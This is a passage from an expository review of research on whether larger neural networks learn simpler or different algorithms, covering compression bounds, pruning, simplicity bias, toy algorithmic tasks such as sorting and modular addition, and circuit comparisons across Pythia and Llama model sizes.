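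That last step is uncertain because Maddox and colleagues computed only about the hundred largest curvatures of each network, on the grounds that the rest contribute negligibly. A long tail of moderate curvatures would undermine this. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a network's compressibility depends mainly on degeneracy rather than curvature. Degeneracy means that some combinations of weights can change without changing the function. The paper measures it with the local learning coefficient, which tracks how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance for error tightens. In Pythia, a family of open language models, tests on sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters found that models with a higher coefficient generally compressed less well. With quantization, the relation was linear over much of training.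 Practical compression therefore seems to track a well-founded kind of complexity, but this agreement doesn't show whether larger or smaller networks are simpler.

Wilson also cites bounds based on models' actual compressed sizes. These bounds can improve as models grow in the second descent of double descent. For language models, the early bounds of this kind that covered whole documents required compressing the model by a factor of more than 100. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), this much compression severely degrades the model.

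### A bound for language models

Finzi and colleagues, a group that includes Wilson, derived a bound that needs much milder compression. It covers compute-optimal models, which get the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. These train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Loss here is the average surprise at the next token, in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With high probability,

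test loss ≤ training loss + *C* ln *V* + √(2*C*) + Σ√*C* + quantization gap

The test loss is that of a quantized and slightly smoothed copy of the model, and *V* is the number of different tokens. *C*, the description length per training token, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible amount.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 70 million or more parameters, rounding the weights to 4 bits. They dropped the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantize properly. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, *C* is 0.139 at every size. The table uses 50,000 for *V*, their fitted curve for Σ, and the quantization gap from their worked example.

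| Term | What it pays for | Nats per token | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* ln *V* | Describing the model | 1.50 | Constant |
| √(2*C*) | Smoothing, which gives every token some probability so that no single mistake costs too much | 0.53 | Constant |
| Σ√*C* | Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.28 at 70 million parameters, 0.12 at 6.9 billion | Shrinks |
| Quantization gap | Extra loss from rounding the weights | About 0.1 | Shrinks |

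About nine-tenths of the guaranteed gap at 6.9 billion parameters therefore comes from terms that do not shrink. They would shrink if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter, and other groups using better rounding methods have found that they do. At 3 bits, the first term falls to about 1.1. But this is still far from Wilson's claim, because even going from 16 bits to 1 bit would reduce the number of bits per parameter by a factor of only 16, while the largest model in the table has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

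We can infer almost nothing about a network's algorithm from a guarantee about the gap between its training and test loss. A network that gives every token the same probability has no gap, even though it has learned nothing. The guarantee also covers only how well the model would predict if the next token were redrawn in the same contexts as in the training text. It doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of text, let alone longer sums. A large model could satisfy it by learning better algorithms, storing more facts or learning more tasks.

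### How much information training puts in

Finzi and colleagues also estimated the information in a model without counting its parameters. They used a thought experiment in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using as many bits for each token as the current network's loss on it, measured in bits. Both then train on that token, so their networks stay identical. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text with the final network, is an upper estimate of the information in the network. On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

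For the Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly as 600,000 × √*N* bits, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model with a hundred times the parameters had an estimate about ten times as large. By this fit, the 70-million-parameter model contains at most 72 bits per parameter and the 6.9-billion-parameter model at most 7. Neither limit is tight, since rounding each parameter to 4 bits already stores both models in less space. The estimate gives a lower limit than 4-bit rounding only above around 20 to 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues say that the argument doesn't explain why the loss curve has the shape that makes information grow so slowly.

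If we take the measurements at face value, the larger model is simpler per parameter but more complex in total. This doesn't refute Wilson, because the larger model was also trained on about a hundred times as much text, so it had more to learn.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to image classifiers. They proved that the expected remainder is at least the description length of the weights for networks that nearly fit their training data and meet a further condition that nobody can check directly. Across 540 networks of varying depth trained on CIFAR-10, the remainder's correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Part of this correlation probably comes from the procedure itself, which scores each block of images before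 the network trains on it and so already measures performance on new images. The correlation also pools networks of all depths, so it can't show whether deeper ones were simpler.

### When more data justifies a longer solution

Marty and colleagues compared networks with an ideal compressor. In this comparison, stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while correcting its mistakes takes more bits as the number of examples grows. Suppose a crude rule takes 1,000 bits to state and 0.5 bits per label to correct, and a better rule takes 10,000 bits to state and 0.1 bits per label to correct. The better rule takes fewer bits in total only when there are more than 22,500 examples.

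The experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether the digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Every image also had a small watermark at the edge, which a network could use only by memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns. When colour competed with shape, networks relied on colour at first and switched to shape as the training set grew. When shape competed with informative watermarks, networks eventually switched from shape to the watermarks as the training set grew, and a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

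The simplest solution is not always the best one for training to find. Using colour was too simple a solution. Using the watermarks was more complex, and the training data justified it, but it fails when the watermarks change. If a measurement finds that a large language model is more complex than a small one, the difference may just reflect the large model's larger training set. To isolate the effect of size, we need to compare networks of different sizes trained on the same data.

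### Pruning networks of different widths

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers at widths from 0.1 to 5 times a default, then removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time, without retraining. A network's effective density is the share of weights left when its accuracy has dropped by 5%. If a wide network learned the same compact solution as a narrow one and didn't use its other weights, the number of surviving weights would stay constant as width increased, and the density would fall sharply.

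The table shows results for plain networks on MNIST, all trained to the same loss. The number of surviving weights is the total number of weights times the average density.

| Width | Total parameters | Density if the core stayed the same size | Measured density | Surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | about 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | about 64,000 |
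| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | about 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | about 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | about 622,000 |

The widest network has 81 times the parameters of the narrowest and keeps about 37 times as many weights after pruning. The pruned network is still bigger than the unpruned network at double width. In residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, density hardly changed, from 55.0% at the smallest width to 54.4% at double width. Schoots and colleagues conclude that training tends to use a large portion of whatever parameters are available.

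This is the most direct evidence against Wilson's claim, but it depends on pruning, which is a crude way to compress a network. Small weights can be essential and large ones redundant, so a better method might find a much smaller core. The training also didn't use weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and would presumably have made more of them prunable. Pruning is also poor at detecting repetition. A wide network might run ten slightly different copies of a small network's procedure and average the results. It would then be more precise and have many more weights that matter, but its algorithm would be the same.

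Schoots and colleagues also suggest that features that share units in narrow networks may get their own units in wider ones. The wider network would then have more working parts but might be easier to understand. They tested this only indirectly, using earlier measurements of how selectively units respond, and the results were mixed.

### Preferences for simple sequences

Another approach is to measure what networks predict instead of what they store. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the 2020 GPT-3 models on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formulas combined the number 2 and the position *i* in the sequence using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest formula that produces it.

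The GPT-3 models gave exponentially lower probability to sequences as their complexity increased. Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version, gave simple sequences higher probability than the much smaller Ada did. Wilson cites this as evidence that larger language models have a stronger simplicity bias.

The result accurately describes the models' predictions, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Wilson draws. Every sequence in the test follows a formula, so a model that is better at spotting arithmetic patterns will give them higher probability. A steeper fall with complexity wouldn't establish Wilson's conclusion either, because a model that can't recognize any formula gives a flat line, while one that has learned to recognize only the easy ones gives a steep line. The larger model could produce the same result just by having learned more patterns, so the result doesn't show how either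 model computes the patterns they share.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that untrained GPT-2 models favour repetitive sequences, and that training strengthens this bias. Some of the bias toward simple outputs therefore comes from the models' design rather than from training.

### Short files and short programs

A deeper problem with all these measurements is that a compressible network need not run a short program. A network that stores a table of three-digit sums answers by looking them up, yet an ideal compressor would shrink it to almost nothing, because a short program can generate the table.

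A network's weights can also compress poorly even though its algorithm is simple. Suppose a network adds numbers by the schoolbook method and has two layers with no nonlinear function between them. If we multiply the first layer's weights by a random rotation and the second layer's by the opposite rotation, the two cancel, and the network gives the same answers by the same method. But both layers' weights now look like noise, so an ordinary compressor can barely shrink them.

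Whether measured complexity rises or falls during training depends on the information available to the compressor. Finzi and colleagues treat an untrained network as containing almost no information, since its design and random seed are enough to reproduce every weight, so on their account training adds information. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) treats the same random weights as highly complex because they have no visible structure, and reports that complexity falls as networks learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power, which include any compressor that researchers can run. Such observers cannot predict the output of a pseudorandom generator, even though a short program produces it.

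Measuring simplicity from a network's outputs avoids the problem of noisy-looking weights. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two inputs and scores how much the high powers contribute. Across 27 training configurations of one image classifier, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Because the score depends only on outputs, it doesn't change when the weights are rotated in a way that preserves the function, but it also can't distinguish between different methods that produce the same outputs.

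## Small networks trained at several sizes on one algorithmic task

Researchers can most easily look inside a network and identify its algorithm when the network is small and has learned a single task that people already know how to solve. They can then train the same design at several sizes to check whether size changes the algorithm.

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers. A transformer represents each item of its input, such as a number, by a list of values called an embedding. The length of this list is the embedding width. Each layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from other positions in the input, using weights that add up to 1. Each set of weights is called a head, and a layer can have several heads working in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

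### Sorting

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, for example from the range 1 to 256. The network reads the list, then writes the numbers one at a time from smallest to largest. One layer is enough for this task. There are about 10²⁵ ways to pick 16 numbers from 256, and training used new lists at every step, so the networks could not succeed by storing answers.

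Networks that differed only in their random starting weights all learned to sort 16 numbers almost perfectly. Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in each network. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, others got almost none right, and very few fell in between. Switching off the first attention layer broke all of them. So training had produced two kinds of solution, a single-stage one that doesn't need the second attention layer and a two-stage one that does.

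In the single-stage solution, the attention layer puts most of its weight on the number that should come next and some on slightly larger numbers. About 3.6 numbers get more than 4% of the weight each. The feed-forward parts then apparently pick the right number from this mix.

In the two-stage solution, which layer finds the next number depends on how far it is from the current one. The first layer can usually find it alone when the gap is small, and the second takes over as gaps get larger. For medium gaps, the first layer seems to give the second a rough upper limit. When the researchers forced the first layer's attention onto a chosen number, the second layer's attention usually moved to a number between the current one and the chosen one. The second layer therefore needs to search only a small part of the list. It puts its largest weight on the correct number about 99.5% of the time,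 compared with 86% for the first layer.

This difference matters for longer lists because their numbers are closer together. If a list has *K* numbers from a range of *N*, the average gap is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). For numbers up to 256, that is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 4 in a list of 64. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. After training on lists of 16 numbers, two-stage networks sorted lists of every length up to 256 almost perfectly, but single-stage networks did not. The single-stage networks failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, so the longer lists revealed a flaw they already had. A random test at the training length would almost never include such short lists.

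Gatmiry and colleagues also varied the embedding width, using numbers up to 256 and one head per layer, and compared 70 successful runs at each width. At width 32, all 70 runs learned the two-stage solution. The two solutions were about equally common at widths of 60 to 62, and at width 80 every run learned the single-stage solution. A layer of width 80 has about six times as many weights as one of width 32.

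Size clearly changed the algorithm here, so precision can't be the whole explanation. But the wider networks learned the algorithm that fails on longer lists, though it needs only one round of attention instead of two. Nobody measured which algorithm has the shorter description.

The proposed explanation is that a wider embedding has more room to keep 256 numbers distinct, so a single attention layer can distinguish them with smaller weights. Because training starts from small weights, it should reach such a solution sooner. Increasing the range of numbers had the opposite effect, as this explanation predicts. Nearly all runs were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512.

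However, the starting weights also have a strong effect. In a set of 100 runs with numbers up to 128 and the same spread of starting weights (0.01) in both layers, 26% were two-stage. When the second layer's spread was raised to 0.013, all runs were two-stage, and when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead, none were. This is probably because the layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates and learns the task first. When both layers started with very large weights, nearly all runs were single-stage. Starting scale could therefore explain some of the effect of width, because a wider layer with the same spread per weight adds up more terms and produces larger outputs at the start.

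Other ways of enlarging the network had different effects.

| Change | Solutions reached | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding width from 32 to 80, one head per layer | Two-stage share falls from 100% to 0% | Worse, because single-stage networks with one head fail on them |
| Two heads per layer instead of one, at width 64 | All single-stage | All networks succeed |
| Four layers instead of two, one head per layer | All networks need at least two attention layers | All networks succeed |

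The comparison with the four-layer networks is loose because they trained with a different learning rate and for fewer steps. With smaller starting weights in the last three layers, 14 of the 50 four-layer networks ended up needing only the first attention layer, and these again failed on longer lists. But at equal starting scales, extra depth seems to have favoured the solution that generalizes, while extra width favoured the one that doesn't.

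The result for heads further limits the width finding. A second head adds no parameters, because the two heads split the existing width. Yet two-layer networks with two heads sorted longer lists at every width and starting scale the researchers tried, whichever solution they had learned. Practical transformers have many heads per layer, so the harm from width may be specific to this simplified design.

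Finding the smallest number in a list gave the opposite pattern. The numbers went up to 4,096 and could repeat, and the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated numbers, possibly because many copies of a wrong answer can outweigh one right answer. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to a score, so if the smallest number has score *a*₁ and there are *n* copies of the second smallest with score *a*₂, the smallest gets more total weight only if *a*₁ − *a*₂ > ln *n*. For 100 copies, the scores must differ by more than about 4.6. Two-stage networks handle some of these cases better, but fail when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

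Gatmiry and colleagues did not vary width for this task. If width favours single-stage solutions here too, wider networks would generalize better at finding the minimum and worse at sorting. Whether this inductive bias helped or hurt would then depend on which rare inputs became common. Results on a third task, paying an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits, resembled those for sorting, but the type of solution was less strongly linked to performance on longer problems.

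### Modular addition

Furman's example of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its sharp rise in test accuracy, long after it had memorized its training data, is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it had learned, which they call Fourier multiplication:

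1. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It adds the two angles using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
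4. It does this for several values of *k* and adds up the scores.

The fourth step is necessary because one circle separates some answers poorly. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The main network used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

To check that the network worked this way, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. The network did worse than chance when they removed the five chosen frequencies. When they kept only those five, its test loss fell by 70%, so the other parts were slightly harmful.

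The network changed gradually, even though its test accuracy jumped. It memorized its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular method while test accuracy stayed low. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost the memorized answers, and test accuracy rose. Someone who had stopped training at 5,000 passes would have concluded that the network had only memorized its training pairs.

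Weight decay drove this process, because the circular method needs less total weight than the stored answers. Networks trained without weight decay or any other regularization did not grok. A network trained on 10% or 20% of the possible pairs did not generalize within 40,000 passes, while one trained on 60% or more generalized immediately. This fits Branwen's argument that enough data favours the general algorithm over stored answers.

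Size had less effect, at least in the one comparison Nanda and colleagues made. They trained five networks with two layers instead of one, and all of them learned a version of the same method with three to five frequencies. These versions were somewhat less precise, with higher test losses than the main one-layer network.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers of different widths to add modulo 59. They found two methods, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The first, which they call Clock, is the one Nanda and colleagues described. The second, Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added and works out the answer from that point's direction from the centre.

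On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that gives the right answer, 4. The midpoint between 8 and 8 is 8, and 8 + 8 is also 4 modulo 12. So two opposite directions, 2 and 8, stand for the same answer, like opposite slices of a pizza. But the midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, which has no direction. Pizza therefore can't distinguish these pairs, although the first adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give only a weak signal.

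Clock gives answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and Pizza multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensated for the near-zero scores by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4% with three circles. A network that used Clock got every sum right with three.

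Clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which the feed-forward part can compute easily. To see which method networks learn, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention the network could use, from none (equal weights on all positions) to all of it. Networks with little attention learned Pizza, and networks with more learned Clock. They also varied the width from 32 to 512, and found that wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock instead of Pizza.

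Near this boundary, a wide network tends to learn Pizza where a narrow one would learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues think this is because widening a network strengthens its feed-forward part more than its attention. Similarly, wide networks in the sorting result did without some attention. All the runs in the comparison had 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so the difference reflects inductive bias rather than fit. It's hard to call Pizza more elegant, however. Its operations are simpler, but each Pizza circle has blind spots that a Clock circle lacks, and both methods end up correct on every pair. They also can't be tested on bigger inputs, since the task contains only the 59 numbers.

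The deeper networks' solutions were harder to recognize. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two, three or four layers. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not work out the algorithms these networks used, so it is unclear whether the deeper networks' methods were better or worse.

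Researchers now dispute whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that they are not. They start from an earlier finding that each unit in the first feed-forward layer receives roughly the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. The layer as a whole represents the midpoint that Pizza uses if the two waves are aligned, and keeps the two positions separate if they are not. They prove that under these conditions, the first layer can't contain the representation that Clock requires.

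Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and found aligned waves in those with full attention and those with none. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock had the midpoint pattern. In both types of network, the units also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the distinguishing feature of Pizza. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of combined, kept the positions separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the midpoint pattern as a flattened version of the pattern in which they are separate.

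If they are right, the effect of width that Zhong and colleagues found is a shift between variants of a single algorithm. They did not test this, because all their networks had 1,024 units per layer. The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Both groups agree that the networks add numbers using circles, but disagree about the steps in between. A claim that a larger network has learned "a different algorithm" can therefore be true at one level of detail and false at another.

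Networks could still become more precise at the steps that both groups accept. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the feed-forward part of a Pizza network as doubling the angle of the midpoint by numerical integration, which means approximating the area under a curve by adding up many samples. If each unit supplies one sample, a wider layer would usually make the sum more accurate without changing the method.

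### Regression from examples in the prompt

In a third group of experiments, the task is itself to learn something. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave transformers prompts containing examples, each with a list of feature values and a target. In each prompt, the target was a weighted sum of the features, with weights the network had not seen before. The network had to predict the target for a new list of features. Its own parameters stayed fixed, so it had to infer the weights while processing the prompt.

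Several statistical methods solve this problem, but they give different answers when there are fewer examples than features. Least squares finds the smallest weights that fit the examples exactly. Ridge regression also penalizes large weights, so its weights are somewhat smaller and don't quite fit. Gradient descent starts with weights of zero and adjusts them step by step towards a fit.

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers at several depths and compared their predictions with those of each method.

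| Layers | Closest known method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the match is poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Increasing the width had a similar effect. With 8 features, a network needed a width of at least 16 to come close to ridge regression, and with 16 features it needed a width of 32. The examples contained no noise, so least squares is the best method here, and the larger networks came closest to it.

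These methods are more closely related than their names suggest, so the results may not show that larger networks learn better algorithms. For the earlier case of a single example with feature values 0.5 and 1 and target 1, least squares gives the weights (0.4, 0.8), and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 gives (0.33, 0.67). One step of gradient descent, with a suitable step size, gives (0.25, 0.5). A second step gives (0.34, 0.69), which is almost the ridge answer, and further steps approach least squares. A series of networks that all run gradient descent, with more steps in the deeper ones, could therefore produce roughly the same table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes gradient descent as the result of iterative approximation with finite computation.

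On that reading, a deeper network runs more steps of the same algorithm instead of a different one. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can carry out one step of gradient descent, and that more steps need proportionally more layers. A one-layer network may be too shallow to carry out a second step, in which case its failure is not evidence about which algorithms training tends to produce.

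The comparison across sizes used only the networks' predictions, so it can't settle the question. The researchers also looked inside trained networks, but didn't compare sizes. They used small auxiliary networks to recover a summary of the examples from around layer 7 and the inferred weights from around layer 12. The textbook methods use both quantities and would need to compute them in that order. This makes it more plausible that the network was running a recognizable procedure, but several procedures compute the same two quantities.

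A match with least squares also does not always mean a better algorithm. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the targets, their large network instead matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. Resembling ridge regression is correct for a deep network on noisy data, even though it is a shortcoming in a shallow network on clean data. The large network had learned a method that adapts to its training conditions, which is an advantage but does not mean the procedure is shorter or faster.

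Factors other than size also affect what networks learn from prompts. Gatmiry and colleagues cite studies by Park and colleagues (2024) and Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) in which models shifted between memorizing and generalizing strategies depending on the diversity of the training data and the length of training.

### Parity

The effects of data, training time and size are easier to separate in a task with a very short rule that is hard to find. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on parity, where the input is a string of bits, half of which matter. The network must predict whether the number of ones among the bits that matter is odd or even. With 18 bits there are 48,620 ways to choose the nine that matter, so specifying the rule takes only about 16 bits of information, while a full table of answers would have 262,144 entries. The rule is hard to find because a network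 that has identified eight of the nine bits still does no better than chance.

Paren compared transformers with plain networks that have no attention, each at three widths, the largest 20 times the smallest. With 10,000 training steps, wider networks could learn parities on longer strings. The smallest plain network, with about 2,000 parameters, reliably learned parity for strings of up to 18 bits when it saw new examples at every step. The smallest transformer, with about 40,000 parameters, struggled with 8 bits. The choice of design therefore mattered much more than the parameter count.

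Within each design, wider networks seem more likely to learn the rule within 10,000 training steps. This supports the idea that extra parameters make good solutions easier to reach. It doesn't show that they change which solution training tends to produce, because a network that hasn't learned the rule by then might still learn it later.

Paren's other results show that a fixed training time can be misleading. A transformer of the middle width learned 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, its accuracy on new strings fell to 74%. It had fewer training steps per example and did not fit even its training data. When training time increased in proportion to the data, the larger data sets let the transformer learn longer parities.

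In one comparison, Paren doubled the width and the number of training steps and used 30 times as many examples, and the larger transformer did worse. It was trained on each example about 21 times, compared with 320 times for the smaller one. Someone who looked only at the final scores could mistake the worse result for a harmful effect of size on inductive bias.

Too little data caused a different failure, memorization. With 2,400 examples of 18-bit parity, the middle-sized transformer got 99% of its training examples right but only 54% of new ones. The amount of data and the length of training determined whether it memorized the examples, found the rule or did neither. Paren measured only accuracy. A network that gets every new string right must be using the correct bits, but its accuracy doesn't show how it computes their parity, or whether wide and narrow networks compute it the same way.

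Parity and the other tasks each have an exact rule, and each network had only that rule to learn. This rules out the coverage explanation, which makes the experiments easier to interpret but less like language-model training. The range of sizes is also small. The sorting networks that showed the clearest effect of width differed about sixfold in layer size, while commercial language models can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether larger models trained on natural data also learn different algorithms depending on their starting weights.

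## Circuits compared across language models of different sizes

Language models do many tasks, so researchers usually pick a narrow one, search for the circuit that performs it in small and large models, and compare the circuits.

### Finding and checking a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. A good language model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink, the right continuation is "John". Researchers treat each attention head and each feed-forward part as a component, and record what each one passes to later components while the model reads the second prompt. They then run the model on the first prompt and overwrite some of the connections with the recorded values. If the model still answers "Mary", it did not need those connections. A circuit passes the check if the model still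 behaves the same way when they overwrite everything outside the circuit.

Testing every connection separately takes too long in a large model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the importance of all connections at once using gradients, which show how a small change in each value would affect the result. They ranked the connections and looked for the smallest set, or circuit, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. There is no definitive way to check that such a circuit contains every relevant part.

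### Four tasks in Pythia

The Pythia models suit a comparison of sizes because their developers trained them all on the same data and published 154 snapshots of each from different points in training. Tigges and colleagues used four tasks to trace circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens, and to test performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

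| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The prompt about John and Mary | "Mary" | 0.72 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 0.6 |

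By the end of training, all the models except the smallest performed about equally well on each task, and most had learned a given task after a similar number of tokens. On the indirect-object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than the mid-sized models, at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm stayed the same across sizes for the indirect-object task. It has three steps:

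1. Some heads detect that one name has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. "Name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output, while "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, they measured how much of the effect ran through heads of the expected type. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable during training even though individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, one name-mover head abruptly stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, but the model's performance did not drop correspondingly. The only structural difference they report is that this model lacked one type of head for detecting repeated names, which the larger models had.

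This is good evidence that a model 17 times as large still uses the same algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the larger model uses nothing else, because the test covers only types of head that researchers had already described in other models. Where those types account for just over half of a step, another method could contribute to the rest.

The circuits grew with the models, but the correlation was statistically significant only for the greater-than task. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Tigges and colleagues found that the extra heads mostly took on the same roles as existing ones instead of specializing. The precision account predicts this internal structure, but here the additional copies brought no visible gain in final performance.

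Tigges and colleagues also warn that they chose tasks that small models can do. More complex tasks allow more varied algorithms and might show different trends. If a model with 160 million parameters already picks the right name, a larger one has little to gain from a better method.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) extends the result to larger models. It examined filler–gap dependencies, a grammatical pattern in which a word such as "what" fills a gap later in the sentence, as in "what Mary ate". In every size of Pythia it tested, the same localized mechanism handled several constructions of this type. In models with more layers, the mechanism was in earlier layers. The versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which differ only in width, had similar results. Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters showed the same trends.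 For this task at least, neither extra width nor extra depth seems to have led to a new procedure.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a better place to look for differences, because there are many ways to do it and models of different sizes get different scores. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The prompts were arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fit in a single token.

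In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward parts of the later layers compute the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this computation. Most of these units follow a narrow rule. One responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the answer has a 5 as its middle digit. The model reaches the right answer by combining small contributions from many rules, none of which gives the answer alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one rule.

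To check that the rules matter, they switched off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, starting from the first snapshot they studied that did arithmetic well. The heuristics built up gradually, and they found no sign that these had replaced an earlier method or were later replaced. By contrast, the small network trained on sums modulo 113 memorized them first and then switched to a general method.

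| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The larger Llama model also used a sparse set of heuristic units rather than a tidier algorithm, and switching off the relevant units sharply reduced its accuracy. It did much better than the smaller model at multiplication but worse at division. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that its bag of heuristics is more sophisticated, partly because of its size. Model families differ much more than the two Llama models do. Llama3-8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B but gets more than three times as many additions right, so training data or design probably matters more here than the number of parameters.

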